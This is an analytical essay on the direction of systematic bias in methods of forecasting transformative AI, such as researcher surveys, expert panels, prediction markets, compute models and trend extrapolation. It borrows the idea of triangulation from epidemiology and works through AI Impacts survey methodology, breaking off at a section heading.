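# The direction of bias in methods of forecasting transformative AI

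## What the methods date, and what it means for a date to be biased

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters poll researchers, run forecasting tournaments, read market prices, model the computing power that a sufficiently capable system would need, extend trends in test scores, or listen to the companies that build the systems. The resulting dates run from 2027 to some time after 2100. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, and some from flaws that push a method's answers towards dates that are too early or too late. Much of it also comes from forecasters dating different events, often under the same name.

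### The events

The term *transformative AI* goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the AI's effects but not its abilities. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the target of a survey series that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, is defined by ability, and is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions add robotic skills or a maximum price, or cover only office work, so a date for AGI means little unless the definition is given.

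The RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) sorts such targets by stage. *Capability* comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people use that ability widely in products and workflows. *Transformation* begins when the effects become measurable on a large scale in productivity, labour markets or national security. HLMI belongs to the capability stage and transformative AI to the transformation stage.

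The review is a useful overview of the field, but it states that language models did the primary drafting, and some details don't match the original works. For instance, one passage defines HLMI by a much lower bar, doing most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

### The methods

Surveys put the question to people who publish AI research. The newest in the series is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose answers date from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026. This report takes the survey's headline dates from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

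Expert panels survey the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest answers on AGI.

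Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, while participants in betting markets also stake money. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours follows the Metaculus forecast in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Interest rates and share prices reflect expectations less directly. Investors who expected an AI boom soon would have less reason to save, which would raise interest rates, and they would pay more for shares in the companies likely to profit. Neither measure gives a date, so an economist has to infer one using a model.

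Compute models estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and project when somebody could afford it. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020, which bases its estimates on the human brain and evolution. Base-rate models ignore nearly all detail about current systems. Tom Davidson's version treats the decades of AI research so far as a run of failed trials and estimates how likely the next trial is to succeed. The research institute Epoch AI has summarised both models side by side.

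Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve until it crosses a threshold. The newest example is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It extrapolates several measures of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The last kind of forecast is a statement by a company leader, such as the one Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made at Davos in January 2026 (recorded in Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026).

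| Method | Event | Forecast | Given in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Prediction platform | AGI on a four-part test that includes robotics | 50% by 2033 | February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
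| Compute model | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 | July 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Base rates | Transformative AI or AGI | 20% by 2100 | 2021 | Epoch AI |
| Trend extrapolation | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Company leader | AI does most software engineering from end to end | Within 6 to 12 months | January 2026 | Observer |

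Hardly any two rows date the same thing. Amodei's forecast could come true on schedule with HLMI still decades away.

### Early bias, late bias and target mismatch

Suppose that an event truly arrives in year $T$ and that a method gives the year $F$. The error then has two parts:

$$F - T = b + e$$

Here $e$ is random error, which varies between respondents or data points, and $b$ is systematic bias, which shifts them all in the same direction. A method has an **early bias** when $b$ is negative, meaning its date is earlier than the true date, and a **late bias** when $b$ is positive. The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are ambiguous. 80,000 Hours calls researchers' past estimates "too pessimistic" because the dates were too late, but a reader who fears the technology would call a late date optimistic.

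Collecting more answers reduces random error but not bias. Researchers have given AI Impacts dates from the next few years to hundreds of years ahead, and one more outlier among 1,580 answers barely moves the median. But if company leaders name early dates partly because early dates help them raise money, polling ten more of them makes the estimate more precise without making it less biased.

Comparing two forecasts brings in a further term:

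$$F_1 - F_2 = (T_1 - T_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

The first bracket is **target mismatch**, the gap between the true dates of two different events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both forecasts can be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist is dating its consequences.

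Nobody knows how large that first bracket is. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and then only an even chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within a further ten years. If his two dates were read as forecasts of the same event, they would appear to conflict by about a decade.

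Forecasts can also use the same word for different events. Metaculus and LEAP both ask about AGI, and their medians are 17 years apart. LEAP requires a commercial system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and a majority of panelists must agree that it exists. Metaculus requires robotic skills, which makes its test harder, but 80,000 Hours points out that it does not require long independent projects or new scientific insight, which makes it easier. It is therefore unclear which event should come first.

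Target mismatch does not explain every gap between dates, as the 2024 survey shows. Its median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. Sarma and colleagues, discussing the same gap in the previous round, say that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a case of target mismatch. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write of occupations becoming "fully automatable", which is a matter of feasibility. Occupations are bundles of tasks. If machines can do every task, then on a plain reading they can do every occupation, so the occupations date should come no later than the HLMI date.

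The first bracket can therefore explain very little of the 56-year gap, and with so many respondents, random error cannot plausibly explain the rest. At least one of the two answers must be heavily biased: the HLMI date is too early, the date for occupations is too late, or both. The gap alone does not show which, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why it is so wide.

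### Medians, conditional medians and fixed dates

Most of these forecasts are probability curves summarized by a single year. AI Impacts collects pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The combined curve gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The *median* is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and a *probability by a fixed date* is the height of the curve in that year.

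Whether forecasts seem to agree can depend on which of the two summaries we compare. In Epoch AI's table, Cotra's compute model gives a probability of 8% by 2030 and Davidson's base-rate model gives 6%, so somebody who only cares about the next few years could treat the models as interchangeable. But the probabilities by 2050 are 47% and 11%, and the medians are 2052 and somewhere beyond 2100, at least 48 years apart.

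A *conditional median* is the median assuming that some condition holds. LEAP's 2050 is an example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$, which is around 2057 if the probability rises linearly from 2050 to 2065. This treats the panel's median answers as though one person gave them all, which is only roughly right. It is easy to mistake 2050 for the unconditional median, which is about seven years later.

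Other conditions are vaguer. Sandkühler and colleagues report their probabilities on the supposition that "science continues undisrupted", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both conditions remove futures in which progress stalls, so the date is earlier than the one the forecaster would give without the condition. A reader who forgets the condition ends up with an early bias, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. It is an open question whether there will be a deliberate slowdown. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slower development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article.

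### Why the final error is out of reach

People disagree about whether any of these events has already happened. The same article notes a hint from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's model Astra might mark the start of the AGI era. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which defined AGI as performing at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. On that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some forecasts can't be scored whatever happens. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts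 "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

$T$ is therefore unknown for every method, so nobody can compute $F - T$, and any claim that a method runs early or late is an inference. The arrival of transformative AI would only partly settle the question, because it would supply a single observation. A survey with a median of 2042 puts half its probability before that year and half after, so arrival in either 2035 or 2050 could be consistent with an unbiased forecast.

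Short-run forecasts do resolve, and they provide the most direct evidence for such inferences. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much too little progress, AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Applying these results to arrival dates requires assuming that whatever misled people about the next 18 months will mislead them in the same direction about the whole period until arrival. This is plausible for capability but less so for transformation, because a person can underestimate both the next model and how long firms will take to reorganise around it. Their forecast would then be too late for the first stage and too early for the last.

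A revision alone doesn't show which way the earlier forecast was wrong. The HLMI median moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, but this shows that the 2016 answer was too late only if the 2024 answer is closer to the truth, which is not yet known. Forecasts can also reverse direction. Observer reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* group, which had written a scenario with AGI in 2027, moved its forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. By November the group was giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If those forecasts are for roughly the same target, one of the two revisions moved away from the truth, and it is too soon to know which.

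## Why agreement counts for more when errors run in opposite directions

Epidemiologists also have to judge their methods without knowing the right answer. The experiment that would settle whether a habit or exposure causes disease is often impractical or unethical, and every other study design has flaws. One way they deal with this is *triangulation*, which means studying the same question with several methods that are likely to go wrong for unrelated reasons, and working out which way each method is likely to err.

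### Triangulation in medicine

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, give five minimum criteria. Researchers should:

1. compare at least two approaches, and preferably more, whose main sources of bias differ and are unrelated;
2. check that all the approaches address the same causal question;
3. allow for differences in the length and timing of the exposure;
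4. state the main sources of bias in each approach;
5. state the expected direction of each bias where they can, and ideally include approaches whose biases run in opposite directions.

They don't count several statistical adjustments of one dataset as different approaches, because every version inherits the same unmeasured differences between people. Even separate studies can share a bias. If statins affect the heart through something besides cholesterol, a statin trial and a study of people whose genes mimic statins will both produce estimates of cholesterol's effect that are wrong in the same way. Forecasters would make a similar mistake if they drew two curves through one set of test scores and counted them as two methods.

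In one of their examples, the question is whether breastfeeding lowers a child's later body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height.

| Study design | Main flaw | Likely effect of the flaw | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort studies, up to 355,301 people | Most ignored the mother's social position and weight | Exaggerates any benefit | Lower BMI after breastfeeding, but less so after adjustment |
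| Comparison of Britain with five poorer countries | Richer mothers breastfeed more in Britain, but not in the other countries | Creates a benefit in Britain only | Lower BMI in Britain only |
| Comparisons between siblings | Mothers had to recall years later how they had fed each child | Shrinks any benefit | No clear difference, with too few pairs to be sure |
| Randomised trial of breastfeeding promotion, 17,046 mothers in Belarus | The programme may have encouraged healthy habits in general | Exaggerates any benefit | No difference at age 6.5 or 11.5 |

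The Belarus trial is the most persuasive of these. The programme greatly changed how mothers fed their babies, and if it also nudged families towards healthier living, that flaw should have made their children slimmer. The researchers found no difference, so the flaw can't explain the result. The sibling comparisons showed no clear difference either, but their main flaw would hide a real benefit. Sample size aside, their null result is therefore weaker evidence that there is no benefit than the trial's.

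Lawlor and colleagues also checked whether breastfeeding was associated with pigeons or mice getting into the family home, which it could not plausibly affect. Breastfed children in a British cohort were less likely to be obese at seven. They were also less likely, by about the same margin, to live in a home with pigeons, and more likely to live in one with mice. Differences between the families must explain the associations with pigeons and mice, so they could easily explain the one with obesity too. Lawlor and colleagues conclude that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later BMI.

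Knowing the direction of bias can also help explain a disagreement. Lawlor and colleagues compared three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The estimated benefit was largest in genetic studies, smaller in cohorts and smallest in drug trials. The flaws in the cohorts and trials should exaggerate the benefit, while the genetic estimate seemed nearly free of bias. The likely biases would therefore have produced the opposite order. A better explanation is that the genetic studies reflected the effect of about 55 years of lower blood pressure, the cohorts 13 and the trials fewer than five. The studies were measuring different things, which in forecasting would be target mismatch.

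Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) warn in *Evidence triangulation in health research* that agreement between methods may not justify any more confidence if all the biases run in the same direction and are of similar size.

### Two methods that both give 2035

A small model shows how much the direction matters. It uses the equation from the previous section, with $d_i$ in place of $F$ for the date that method $i$ gives:

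$$d_i = T + b_i + e_i$$

Suppose two methods both give 2035. Each has an even chance of a ten-year bias and is otherwise unbiased. The random error, or noise, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, so about two thirds of these errors are smaller than five years. The prior on $T$ is flat, meaning every year seemed equally likely before the methods were applied.

There are four possibilities, depending on which methods are biased. If neither is, both point to 2035. If both have an early bias, the truth is probably around 2045. If only one has an early bias, the corrected dates are 2035 and 2045, and the noise must have happened to hide a ten-year gap. The difference between two noise terms has a variance of $25 + 25 = 50$, so this is less likely than a case with no gap by a factor of

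$$\exp\left(-\frac{10^2}{2 \times 50}\right) = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

The table gives the centre and relative weight of each possibility in two cases. In the first case, both methods can err only early. In the second, one method can err only early and the other only late.

| Which methods are biased | Both early: centre | Weight | One early, one late: centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2035 | 1 | 2035 | 1 |
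| The first only | 2040 | 0.37 | 2040 | 0.37 |
| The second only | 2040 | 0.37 | 2030 | 0.37 |
| Both | 2045 | 1 | 2035 | 0.02 |

The final weight is tiny because an early bias in one method and a late bias in the other would put their dates 20 years apart, and noise would have to cancel that whole gap for the dates to agree.

Within each row, averaging two noisy dates leaves a variance of $25/2 = 12.5$. The spread of the centres adds to this. For two early biases the result is

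$$12.5 + \frac{1 \times 5^2 + 1 \times 5^2}{1 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1} \approx 30.8$$

which is a standard deviation of 5.5 years around a centre of 2040. If the two early biases always occur together, the middle rows drop out and the standard deviation rises to 6.1. With one early and one late bias, $T$ centres on 2035 with a standard deviation of 4.8.

Opposing biases therefore help mainly by changing where the estimate is centred. They improve precision by only 0.7 years, or 1.3 if the early biases would have occurred together, while the centre differs by five years. We can take the agreed date at face value when the biases oppose each other, but when both are early, the date is five years too early on average.

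Somebody who knew that both methods were biased early could add five years, but the size of that correction depends on the assumed size of the bias, which nobody knows for a real forecasting method. If the possible bias were 20 years and two early methods both gave 2035, $T$ would be around 2045, with a standard deviation of 10.5. With opposed biases, the centre would still be 2035 and the standard deviation would fall to 4.0, because two larger errors are less likely to produce the same date by chance. So precision can also improve a lot when the possible biases are large compared with the noise.

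Taking the agreement at face value assumes that the opposing biases are about equally likely and equally large. If the chance of a bias toward early dates were 80% and the chance of a bias toward late dates stayed at 50%, the central estimate would move to about 2037.

Adding methods with the same bias helps much less. One early-prone method alone puts $T$ at 2040 with a standard deviation of 7.1 years. A second one that agrees narrows the range but leaves the centre at 2040. If the methods are always biased together, the standard deviation can't fall below five years however many agree, because uncertainty about whether the shared bias is present contributes that much on its own.

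### Bracketing

Opposed biases are also useful when the dates disagree. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the truth probably lies between an estimate with an upward bias and one with a downward bias. For forecasts, if one method is known to run early and another is known to run late, then, leaving noise aside,

$$d_{\text{early}} \le T \le d_{\text{late}}$$

The bracket does not show where in the range $T$ falls, and the midpoint is a good guess only if the two biases are about the same size.

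One example is whether light drinking protects against dementia. Pooled cohort studies show the lowest risk among people who drink little or nothing, but unmeasured differences in income and health would exaggerate any protection. Twin studies remove much of this problem, and their main flaw, misclassified diagnoses, would make any effect look smaller. Any real protection should then lie between the two sets of estimates. That range is wide, and the twin studies disagree, since a Swedish one showed no significant link and a Finnish one showed the lowest risk among light drinkers. Two genetic studies showed no sign of protection, which suggests that the effect, if there is any, is near the low end of the range.

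Without a late-running method, forecasts give a lower bound on the arrival date but no upper bound. If two methods are both known to run early and they give 2030 and 2035, the truth is after 2035, so averaging them to about 2032 makes the estimate worse. Lawlor and colleagues reject simple pooling for a related reason. Pooling assumes that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect, while triangulation deliberately includes studies that probably don't. A lower bound can still be informative. If a method that tends to run early gives 2060, that is good evidence for a late arrival, much as the null result in Belarus was good evidence against a benefit.

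Noise and uncertain biases make the ends of the bracket inexact, but the direction of bias still matters. Suppose the methods in the model above give 2035 and 2045 instead of agreeing. $T$ centres on 2040 if the first method is early-prone and the second late-prone, but on 2045 if both are early-prone.

Sometimes the bracket crosses, meaning that the supposedly early method gives a later date than the supposedly late one. The distance between the two dates is

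$$d_{\text{late}} - d_{\text{early}} = (b_{\text{late}} - b_{\text{early}}) + (e_{\text{late}} - e_{\text{early}})$$

If both assumed directions are right, the first bracket can't be negative, so the noise must have caused the crossing. With the noise in the example, a crossing of five years or more would happen about 24% of the time even if neither method were biased, so it would be weak evidence against either direction. A crossing of 20 years or more would happen about 0.2% of the time, so a forecaster who sees one should conclude that at least one assumed direction is wrong, unless the two methods' dates are for different events. Crossings are therefore useful because they can provide evidence against an assumed direction before the event happens.

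### Finding the direction before arrival

The simplest evidence for the direction of a bias is a mechanism, a specific reason for somebody to err one way, such as a company leader's need to raise money. Lawlor and colleagues also argue mostly from mechanism, and they could check some of their reasoning, for instance by confirming that the link between wealth and breastfeeding differed between countries. But a real mechanism can have little effect, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that many biases that are plausible in theory are minor in actual data. One method can also have several biases that push in different directions. A researcher's enthusiasm for the field might make their forecast too early, while not having followed its latest results might make it too late. The direction of the net bias is unknown unless somebody can estimate the size of both effects.

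Like the pigeons and mice, short-run forecasts that have already resolved reveal the suspected bias in cases where the answer is known, but the bias may not carry over to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

Revisions are harder to interpret. Let $P_t$ be a forecaster's probability, at time $t$, that the event will happen by some fixed date such as the end of 2040. If the forecaster is unbiased and uses all the available evidence, then

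$$P_t = E_t[P_{t+1}]$$

where $E_t$ is the average over everything that might happen next, given what is known at time $t$. Anyone who can already tell that next year's probability will probably be higher, on average, should raise this year's. The probability will still move as news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the average move.

Median dates behave differently. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the event a 5% chance of happening in each year, provided it hasn't happened already. The median is about 13.5 years away, in mid-2040. If the event hasn't happened a year later, the median is still 13.5 years away, now in mid-2041. After ten such years it will be in mid-2050. The forecaster has learned nothing and made no mistake, but an observer could think they keep pushing back a failed prediction.

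The probability of arrival by a fixed date also falls if the event doesn't happen, but the chance that it does happen offsets this on average. This forecaster starts with a 51% chance of arrival by the end of 2040. A year later, there is a 5% chance that the event has happened and the probability is 100%, and a 95% chance that it hasn't and the probability is 49%. The average is still 51%. Since we can only study forecasts for events that haven't happened, we should see an unbiased forecaster's probability fall slowly. If the probability rises instead, or the median moves earlier, that is some evidence that the earlier forecast was biased late.

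The strength of that evidence depends on the number of separate revisions. An unbiased forecaster who starts at 20% can reach 60% up to a third of the time. Of the events that reach 60%, 60% must come true, so if more than a third of events got there, more than 20% would come true overall. One large jump is therefore weak evidence of bias. Ten forecasters jumping together add little, because one impressive new system can move surveys, markets and expert panels in the same month, which is closer to one observation than to ten. A run of revisions in the same direction, each prompted by different news, is stronger evidence, because by then an outsider could have predicted the next revision from the earlier ones, and the forecaster should have done so too.

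### Directions chosen to fit the answer

One objection is that people will guess the directions of bias after seeing the results. Somebody who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 could declare that every method with a later date is biased late, while somebody who expects it in 2080 could declare that earlier dates are biased early, and both would claim support from triangulation. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a story from ambiguous findings, and that researchers could test several control outcomes and report only the one that suits them. They suggest registering a protocol before the analysis, but add that nobody has properly studied the benefits and drawbacks of doing this for triangulation.

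For forecasts, this would mean writing down, before the next survey or market reading comes out, each method's expected direction of bias, the reason for it and the finding that would reverse it. This can't be done for dates that are already public. Lawlor and colleagues had the same problem, since they assigned directions to many studies whose results had already appeared. In such cases, a forecaster can use weaker safeguards, such as accepting only mechanisms that would apply whatever date the method had given, and showing how the conclusion changes if a direction is wrong. In the example, relabelling the late-prone method as early-prone moves the centre from 2035 to 2040.

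### What philosophers make of triangulation

The philosophical literature is mostly about whether agreement between different methods supports a conclusion at all. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend relying on such agreement when people don't know which method to trust. Their example is W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s by four methods, all of which he doubted, and relied on estimates that at least three of them supported. They count each method's answer as a vote. Suppose there are four possible answers, and each of three independent methods has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one and a two-in-nine chance of picking each wrong one. Following the majority, and guessing among the methods' answers when all three differ, gives the right answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33%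 for any single method. If one method is perfect and the other two are pure guesswork, but nobody knows which is which, voting gives the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% for picking a method at random.

These results don't carry over to methods with systematic bias. The proofs assume that methods err independently, and that each method either favours the right answer or guesses at random. A method that usually runs ten years early favours a particular wrong answer. If most methods do this, voting will usually give the wrong date, and adding more of them will make that mistake more likely. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated error to future work, but they suggest that two methods that almost always give the same answer should count as one.

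Hudson argues that many celebrated cases of triangulation in science did not actually involve triangulation. Stegenga argues that its defenders choose examples where the methods agreed, when in practice methods often disagree. Others think researchers should find the right method and stick to it. A person who has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 gains nothing when somebody who answers "4" to every sum agrees. Similarly, a forecaster who always says "twenty years away" will eventually agree with a good forecast, but that agreement is no evidence for the forecast.

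Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, test the idea in a model with systematic bias. Each source of evidence tracks the truth, always reports in favour of a hypothesis, or always reports against it. Two favourable reports always confirm the hypothesis more strongly when the reliability of one source is independent of the other's than when the two are either both reliable or both unreliable. This supports Lawlor and colleagues' first criterion.

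Other kinds of variety can weaken the support for a hypothesis. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at 50%, and a source that is 75% likely to be reliable reports that one consequence of the hypothesis has come true, which raises the probability to 79%. The same source then reports that a different consequence has come true, and the probability drops to 67%. Each consequence was unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so two successes make it more plausible that the source reports success whatever happens. An analyst who finds signs of imminent AGI in every indicator they check might deserve the same suspicion.

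The effect of partial independence is also disputed. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) found that making sources somewhat more independent can weaken the support they give, but only when they are very likely to be unreliable. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) replies that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the value of varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

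Their model gives both sources the same tendency to err in favour of the hypothesis, so it tests the value of independence but not of opposite biases. If the model were extended to include a source that could only err against the hypothesis, a favourable report from that source would prove that the consequence it had tested was true, however unreliable the source was in general.

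## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers four times. To get median dates, analysts fit curves to hundreds or thousands of partial answers and average the curves. Bias can therefore come from the choice of respondents, the wording of the question, or the curve fitting and averaging.

### From answers to a date

The survey team invites everyone it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year. Until 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 there have been six. For the latest round, in December 2024, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

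Respondents are randomly assigned one of two formats of the question. Half say how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the medians were 5, 20 and 50 years in the first format, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the second. The median answers therefore put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years in the first format and 40 years in the second.

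To turn three points into a full curve, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a smooth, lopsided curve with two adjustable parameters. The team then averages the curves year by year:

$$\bar{p}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(t)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability, on person $i$'s curve, that HLMI has arrived by year $t$. In the 2023 survey the average reached 50% in 2047, 24 years ahead. Sandkühler and colleagues report that the first format alone gives 17 years (about 2040) and the second 34 (about 2057), so the combined date of 2047 lies between them. Since the team assigned the formats at random, the two groups should be alike, and the format must have caused most of the difference.

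| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Most of the change in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The four new venues don't explain this change, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else.

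### How much the arithmetic matters

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how far the dates depend on the team's methods. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same period. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves that match every point exactly, the combined curve barely changed.

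The method of averaging matters more, mainly at the ends of the curve. Averaging years doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean estimate of the time until there is an even chance that machines can do all occupations was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this, but it gives a minority with strong views a lot of influence. If three researchers give HLMI a 0%, 5% and 55% chance of arriving by 2035, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%. If they give 40%, 95% and 99% for 2090, the mean is 78% and the median is 95%.

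The mean therefore reaches low probabilities sooner than the median does, and high probabilities later. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six questions he checked, though both methods gave about the same year for a 50% chance. Using the mean makes the 2023 survey's date for a 10% chance of HLMI (2027) earlier, but has little effect on its date for a 50% chance (2047).

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 1%. Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean directly, because a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% overrides all the others. He estimates that the ordinary mean has roughly the same effect as moving every forecast below 10% up to 10% and every forecast above 90% down to 90%.

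His largest change was to pool the HLMI and occupations answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question. The pooled median is 2073, compared with 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for occupations in his recalculation. Pooling stops readers from picking whichever date they prefer, but it doesn't remove bias. If the occupations date is decades too late, the pooled date will be too late as well.

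### Who chooses the field and who answers

People who expect little from AI are plausibly less likely to make a career of it, so AI researchers as a group should lean towards early dates. The surveys don't measure this effect, and it may be weak, because a person can enjoy machine learning without having any view on HLMI. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

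According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which build the most capable systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, having too few of them makes the survey date later than a poll of the whole field would give.

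Correcting their share of the sample would not change the date much. The 2023 curve rose from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or slightly under two percentage points a year. Suppose company researchers should have been an extra tenth of the sample and would have given a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047. The combined probability for that year would have been

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 54\%$$

and the median would have been about two years earlier. Their absence matters more if they know something about unreleased systems that other researchers don't, in which case their forecasts may deserve more weight than their numbers suggest. But they also have a stake in their employers' success, which could make their own dates too early.

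Most people invited to take the surveys don't respond. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post by the survey's leader, one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. To try to prevent this, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team gave the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment, typically $50, and sent many reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the later questions.

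The team also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents and compared them with those of respondents. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, this group expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. Their lower response rate therefore makes the survey's average HLMI date later, but probably not by much. If a third of the invitees had studied in Asia, they would make up 28% of the respondents, and adding the missing five percentage points would hardly change the average.

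This comparison can only detect differences in traits the team can look up. Two researchers of the same age, gender and nationality may differ in how exciting they find AI, and the more excited one may be more likely to respond. This could shift the forecast date more than any difference the team measured. In 2023, 85% of the invitees didn't respond. If their average estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 had been 40%, compared with the respondents' 50%, the figure for everyone invited would have been 41.5% and the median date roughly five years later. If their average had been 60%, the median date would have been roughly five years earlier. It isn't clear which is more likely, since people who find talk of HLMI silly may ignore the survey, but so may people who are busy building advanced systems.

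Many of the team's other checks concern the survey's questions about human extinction. For example, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk as the full sample, but this doesn't show whether the forecast dates are biased. In the discussion thread *2022 ai expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could destroy humanity, had affected who took part. AI Impacts had tried several combinations of logos that year and found similar response rates. This is only mildly reassuring, because different logos could attract groups of the same size whose opinions differ.

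### What respondents know and what they stand to gain

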